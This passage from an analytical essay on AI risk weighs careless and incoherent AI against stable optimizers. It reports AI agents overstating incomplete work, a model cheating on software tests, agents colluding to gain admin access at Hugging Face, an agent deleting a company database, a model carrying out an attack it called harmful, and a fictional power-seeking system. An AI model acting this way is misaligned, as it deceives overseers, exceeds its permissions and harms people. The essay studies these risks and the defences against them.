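In the remaining 60% of cases, the developer with the careless tests has made ten good releases and has more reason than ever to trust its tests. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a gap between the reports and the work could go unnoticed for years.

Whether this route involves a hostile act depends on what the careless work fails to stop. In the argument that Greenblatt and Mallen make, it is chiefly a later AI system that seeks power. The careless agents have no harmful goal, but the system that takes control does. Someone who thinks that AI systems will never develop such goals should therefore worry much less about this version of the argument. (Greenblatt also fears that apparent-success-seeking could itself grow into a motive for seizing power, if models learned to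 protect their record of success over longer and longer periods.)

Careless AI work could also cause a catastrophe without any hostile act. For instance, agents working carelessly on the software that protects power grids might leave the same fault at many companies, where it would matter only in a severe storm. This scenario requires no assumptions about the goals of future AI, but the evidence for it is indirect. Smyth, Yang and their colleagues studied software and document reviews, not grid protection, where engineers have other ways to test whether equipment works.

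### Will developers fix it?

Customers don't want to pay for unfinished work, so developers have a strong commercial reason to solve the problem. Greenblatt agrees that this will help. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he had described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are for tasks that are as hard for the models of 2027 as his tasks were for the models he was using. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work.

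He also thought it very likely that similar faults would persist where experts disagree and where checking the work is about as hard as doing it. Safety research may gain little if companies fix the problem by collecting better training data for capabilities research, but both kinds of research should improve if companies find general methods that make models try hard even when nobody can grade the result.

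Half a year later, the quality of AI work is rising quickly, but most of it still falls short. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 met professional standards on 16.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test of economically valuable work, up from 2.5% for the best model in October 2025.

Honesty about the work has improved less clearly. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 misled its users least often, but it still claimed to have covered everything in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews, and admitted the gap in the rest. OpenAI had reported reducing false claims by training a model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure, but the three GPT-5.6 models, released later, were misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR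 recorded a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested. Commercial pressure should remove faults like these first, because a record of the agent's actions is enough to expose them. Their persistence is a reason to doubt that it will soon remove faults that are harder to see.

Developers' own assessments are more favourable. Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low" and judged that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. If that is right, people still do enough of the work to catch many of an agent's mistakes, so careless AI work is unlikely to cause a catastrophe for now. This will be less reassuring as agents take over more of the work.

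Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved worse in his use than Anthropic's reports had led him to expect. He suggests this was partly because his tasks were unusual and partly because Anthropic had optimised the models for its own measures of good behaviour. He suspects that a commercial interest in understating problems may also have contributed. Anthropic does disclose some of these faults, and Smyth and colleagues quote its acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

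Better checking might help even if the models don't improve. Yang and colleagues built a detector, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the record of what the agent did. It scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, while the same model scored about 80% when simply asked to find false claims. A detector like this could catch an agent that claims to have run a test it never ran. It would be less useful for the papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where the agents reported their experiments accurately but drew overly broad conclusions.

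Developers could also plant known faults in safety work, as Smyth and colleagues did in their files, and count how many the agents report. If agents find only six of the ten planted faults, they have probably missed many real ones as well. This method covers only the kinds of fault that people know how to plant, so an agent might find all of those and still miss a danger that nobody on the safety team has thought of.

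## Is incoherence reassuring?

Sohl-Dickstein thought incoherence was reassuring. He expected an AI system that steadily pursued a wrong goal to threaten humanity's existence, whereas one with no consistent goal would cause harm more like industrial accidents or misinformation. He also thought inconsistent behaviour was the more likely failure. Several arguments support his view, and each has a different weakness.

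### Random errors rarely cause large disasters

Most wrong actions do little harm, and mass death usually takes a long series of events. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps, and a malfunctioning system takes each one by chance one time in 20. The probability that it takes all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If AI systems malfunctioned a million times a day, this disaster would happen about once every 28,000 years. A system that aimed for the disaster and got each step right nine times out of ten would succeed in about 35% of its attempts.

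Erratic systems may also never be trusted with anything that dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. In their view, a system has to do well in less important work before an organisation trusts it with important decisions. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory.

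Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence for this. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and they think safety is a major reason. They also found that the cautious Waymo did best among self-driving car companies. Cruise and Uber took more risks, and Cruise lost its licence while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

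The calculation about the ten steps assumes that the AI system has to take all of them itself. In a tightly coupled system, one failure can cause the next. If the AI has a 5% chance of taking the first step, and each of the other nine then has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the probability of disaster is 0.05 × 0.7⁹, or about one in 500. The blackout of 14 August 2003 happened in roughly this way. Power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, and the operators' alarm software had failed. The failures spread without anyone intending it, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Most of them had it back within days, so the blackout fell far short of a catastrophe.

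Early tests are also less reliable than the paperclip example suggests, as two of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in predicting it. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved strangely in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected them. Narayanan and Kapoor use these cases to explain why organisations adopt AI cautiously, but they are equally good evidence that a faulty system can pass its tests and go into use.

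Whether organisations will stay cautious is one of the main points of dispute. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. PocketOS let an agent work where it could find a powerful access token, and the agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds. But PocketOS was a small company, and a power station would probably take more care.

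Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could cause catastrophically widespread data loss. They see such concentration of power as a bigger problem than AI accidents, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. So their argument depends partly on many organisations using many separate systems, each with limited reach.

### An erratic system doesn't work around repairs

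Partial defences work better against accidents than against attackers, because attackers look for a way past them. Suppose that a power company has 100 weak points, all equally likely to fail, and its engineers fix 90 of them. They have prevented 90% of the accidents, but an attacker who knows about the other ten can still get in.

This is why ordinary safety engineering works so well against accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor list many methods that AI developers could borrow from it:

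- fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions;
- circuit breakers, which stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit;
- formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what its specification requires;
- simple, reliable systems that supervise more capable but less reliable ones.

If inconsistent AI systems fail the way pumps and valves do, engineers should learn something from each accident, and the next system should be safer.

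But repair takes time that people may not have. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, ran exercises in which participants responded to an imagined loss of control at an AI company. According to the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the exercises showed that existing methods of monitoring and response lagged far behind what the models could do. Having a person approve every action isn't a good solution either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people would end up approving everything without looking, or that companies that skipped the check would outcompete the rest. Automatic brakes are fast enough, but someone has to choose the right limits before the accident, and the brakes can't undo deaths that have already happened.

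An AI system can also be inconsistent overall and still adapt well for a few days. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably never have worked together without their message board, but they learned from one another's failures during the attack. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that they gained administrative access even though most of their attempts failed. They behaved much more like the attacker who knows about the ten weak points than like a faulty valve. When such an episode ends, the agents lose what they learned unless they have left notes, so survivors do get time to make repairs.

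How well people could repair the damage depends on preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability of a society to absorb a shock and recover. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, agrees but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. The argument that damage can be repaired is weaker if nobody has paid for preparations such as spare transformers.

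### Harmful acts by different copies may not add up

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* doubts that high error-incoherence in a powerful model should reassure anyone. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that high incoherence would be much better than low, because any goal the model pursued without being trained to would vary between instances and from day to day. The researcher accepted that things could still go wrong, and made an exception for models that developers had mistakenly trained toward a bad goal.

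There is a good statistical reason to think incoherence reduces the risk. Suppose a million AI instances each push the world one step left or right at random. The pushes mostly cancel out, so the world typically ends up about 1,000 steps (the square root of a million) from where it started. If all the instances pushed left, it would move a million steps.

By the same arithmetic, a little agreement among the instances can change the outcome. If only 1% of them always push left and the rest push at random, the total is about 10,000 steps to the left, ten times what chance alone would typically produce. Instances of one model share their weights, so they quite likely share a small tendency too.

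Inconsistent actions also cancel out for only some kinds of harm. Two instances trying to run the country in different ways may well block each other. But if one instance wrecks a water system and another wrecks a hospital's records, neither undoes the other's damage. The researcher's argument is therefore good evidence against a gradual seizure of power by an inconsistent model, but much weaker evidence against many separate disasters.

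Critics also objected that a system can be so capable that its inconsistency hardly matters. One commenter on LessWrong rewrote Sohl-Dickstein's argument from the point of view of amoebas. The amoebas observe that cleverer creatures behave less coherently, and conclude that they have little to fear from humans. But people kill vast numbers of amoebas with soap and bleach, mostly without noticing. The commenter thought that Sohl-Dickstein needed to show how fast incoherence grows compared with power, which would be much harder.

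*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes with approval a comment by Lauro Langosco. He suggested asking "how much influence is this system exerting on its environment?" rather than whether it is coherent. Humans may be a mess, but they build roads and helicopters, which would never appear by accident. In his view, a system that is good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous however messy it is. The post also argues that the US Congress, which Sohl-Dickstein's raters considered one of the least coherent organizations, would still gather resources and protect itself if it could do almost anything it wanted.

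The comparison with other species is persuasive, but it shows that shared wants can do harm without a common plan, which is slightly different from what the critics intended. Humans have never had a common plan to destroy forests, but they have destroyed a great many because billions of people want food, timber and somewhere to live. So humanity is like the million instances of which a small share always push left, except that the share is much larger. An AI system with enormous influence and truly random aims would be a different case, with no example in nature. Current agents do have at least one widespread tendency, to finish the task they are given, and in the Hugging Face attack that tendency was enough to bring hundreds of them together.

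Sohl-Dickstein seems to have accepted some of this. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he later said on Twitter that losing control of a collection of hot messes was a worryingly plausible scenario.

### Small failures give warning

An inconsistent system is hard to mistake for a safe one. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that a highly coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative and then act against people without warning. By contrast, he expected inconsistency to be obvious "at every stage of development". People would then have many small failures to learn from before any system was powerful enough to do serious damage.

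The events of 2026 partly support him. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that the year's incidents did little damage but drew a strong reaction, including questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other AI companies and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. 80,000 Hours is a career advice organization that has regarded loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so it was more inclined than most to see the incidents as warnings.

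Warning signs are easier to misread than Sohl-Dickstein implied. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* doubts that inconsistency is always obvious, and points out that a clever, coherent system could pretend to be less coherent than it is, so clumsy mistakes don't prove that a system has no hidden aim. Carlsmith warns against the opposite error. He complains that people who worry about AI often count an episode like Sydney as evidence that safety is hard, but don't count the much larger number of uneventful conversations as evidence that it is easier.

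Small accidents also reveal little about how bad the worst one could be. Suppose that AI accidents kill at least ten people about once a year. How often much larger accidents happen then depends on how quickly they become rarer as they become deadlier:

| Deaths | If accidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare | If they are only about three times as rare |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | Once a year | Once a year |
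| At least 1,000 | Once in 100 years | Once in 10 years |
| At least 1 million | Once in 100,000 years | Once in about 320 years |

Either case would produce about ten accidents in the first ten years. Even in the more dangerous case, there is a 37% chance that none of them would kill 1,000 people, assuming accidents happen independently. The records could therefore look much the same, although a year with a million deaths is about 300 times as likely in the more dangerous case.

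The commenter who wrote about amoebas compared this with insurance. An insurer that sells more policies can predict its losses more accurately as a percentage, but its largest possible loss grows. More powerful AI systems could likewise fail less often but more severely. Also, a fault that appears only after a rare shared trigger may not cause any small accidents first.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true size might be zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for instance, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, until better measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in this category. The AI Futures Project disputes that one can separate out such risks and give them less priority. Accidents with inconsistent systems already happen, so they aren't speculative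 in this sense, but nobody knows how large they can get.

### Will AI systems stay incoherent?

These arguments would matter less if incoherence were temporary. Companies are trying hard to get rid of at least one kind, since customers want agents that can work for days without losing track of their task. METR's estimates of the length of tasks agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, have risen quickly.

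One reader of Sohl-Dickstein's post argued that incoherence is a passing stage. The reader claimed that the standard arguments about AI risk still work if "intelligence" is replaced with "general competence", defined as intelligence multiplied by coherence, because companies select for competence. An incoherent system would struggle to take over the world, but it would also struggle to compete with more coherent systems in the market, and perhaps even in training. Sohl-Dickstein had suggested that evolution might select for coherence in a similar way, since greater intelligence persists only if a creature uses it to survive and reproduce.

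Others in the debate think that this mixes up two kinds of coherence, execution coherence and goal coherence. A person who wants to become more capable might earn money, read textbooks or befriend powerful people, while someone who wants to become more coherent might take a long walk and think about what she really wants. People often do well at the first and never try the second. Training could likewise raise execution coherence much faster than goal coherence. One of the hot mess researchers also noted that companies reduce the total error of their models but make no real effort to change how that error divides into bias and variance.

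A messy system might also make itself, or its successors, more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein thought that intelligent enough systems might examine their own behaviour and correct it, as people perhaps do when they found an organization with a clear mission. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, a system called Agent-4 has many conflicting drives and can't decide which of them are its real goals. It puts off the decision and builds a successor with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. The scenario illustrates how a system could seek power to achieve its goals before it has decided what they are.

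Sohl-Dickstein wrote that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, it would be a sign that people should worry more about AI steadily pursuing wrong goals. Whether this has happened depends on the measure. Graham and colleagues found that larger models gave steadier answers, and Mazeika and colleagues found that their stated preferences were less often circular. Yet Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' consistency on real tasks improved little between 2024 and 2026. Steadier answers to questions are also a long way from a lasting goal, so it is now unclear whether the sign has appeared.

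### Would a more reliable system be safer?

Making an AI system more reliable removes lapses. It also makes the system better at finishing whatever harmful plans it starts.

Suppose an agent does 100,000 tasks. It commits 1,000 random lapses and starts 50 harmful plans, each of which takes 50 steps. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of completing a plan is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so about four plans succeed. Now suppose further training cuts the lapses to 50 and raises the agent's success rate on each step to 99.9%, but doesn't change how often it starts a harmful plan. Its chance of completing a plan is now 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, so about 48 plans succeed. The training has prevented 950 lapses but added about 44 completed plans, so it reduces the total harm only if a completed plan is less than about 22 times as harmful as a lapse.

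These figures are invented, and reliable agents might also start fewer harmful plans. But the example illustrates why having fewer failures does not necessarily make a system safer, since safety also depends on which failures are left. Hägele and colleagues worry that mistakes in the training objective will come to dominate, and they think researchers should give these mistakes relatively more attention.

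Carlsmith's essay, a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that developers could try to make AI systems coherent in some ways and not in others. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange, inhuman drives, which would lead to disaster in a very powerful system. Carlsmith agrees that such drives would be a serious problem in a system that cared about the distant future and worked extremely hard to shape it, because even a small flaw in its values could ruin everything. He thinks developers should avoid building such a system and aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue.

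Carlsmith suggests that an AI system with strange motives might be good enough, provided that it refused the harmful options it actually encountered. He compares it with image-recognition programs, which make odd mistakes on specially altered pictures that would never fool a person but are still reliable enough for many practical uses. He still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such refusals from systems more intelligent than humans, and would want people to move on from that situation quickly.

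If Carlsmith is right, it is best for an AI to be consistently restrained but not consistently ambitious. Mythos 5 came close to the opposite in AISI's simulation, where it usually said that an attack would do harm and then carried it out. Training agents only to work for longer would not fix this and could make it worse.

An inconsistent system and a stable optimizer would call for somewhat different precautions:

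| | Inconsistent system | Stable optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Many small failures, unless a rare trigger causes them | Possibly none before it acts, because it may hide its aim |
| Largest plausible harm | Lasting breakdown of vital systems, and perhaps mass death | Mass death or permanent loss of human control |
| Effect of retrying | A vote before acting removes many errors; repeated actions give more chances of harm | Copies agree on the wrong aim, so a vote doesn't help; after a failure, the system can try a better plan |
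| Suitable defences | Narrow permissions, delays, reversible actions, dissimilar models, spare equipment | Tests for hidden aims, independent monitoring, strict limits on access, a way to shut down every copy |

An episode of goal pursuit is partly coherent and partly incoherent. The model may look inconsistent across thousands of tests, but while one of its instances pursues a plan, people have to deal with something much like a stable optimizer.

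Some precautions work in both cases, such as giving an agent only the permissions that its task requires. Others reduce one risk but increase the other. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defending against uncontrollable superintelligence seems to require strict central control over AI, while accidents and misuse are easier to protect against when no single company or system dominates. A government that allowed only three companies to develop powerful models could monitor each company's models more closely for hidden aims. But if the three companies had equal shares of users, a fault in one company's model would affect a third of all users at once.
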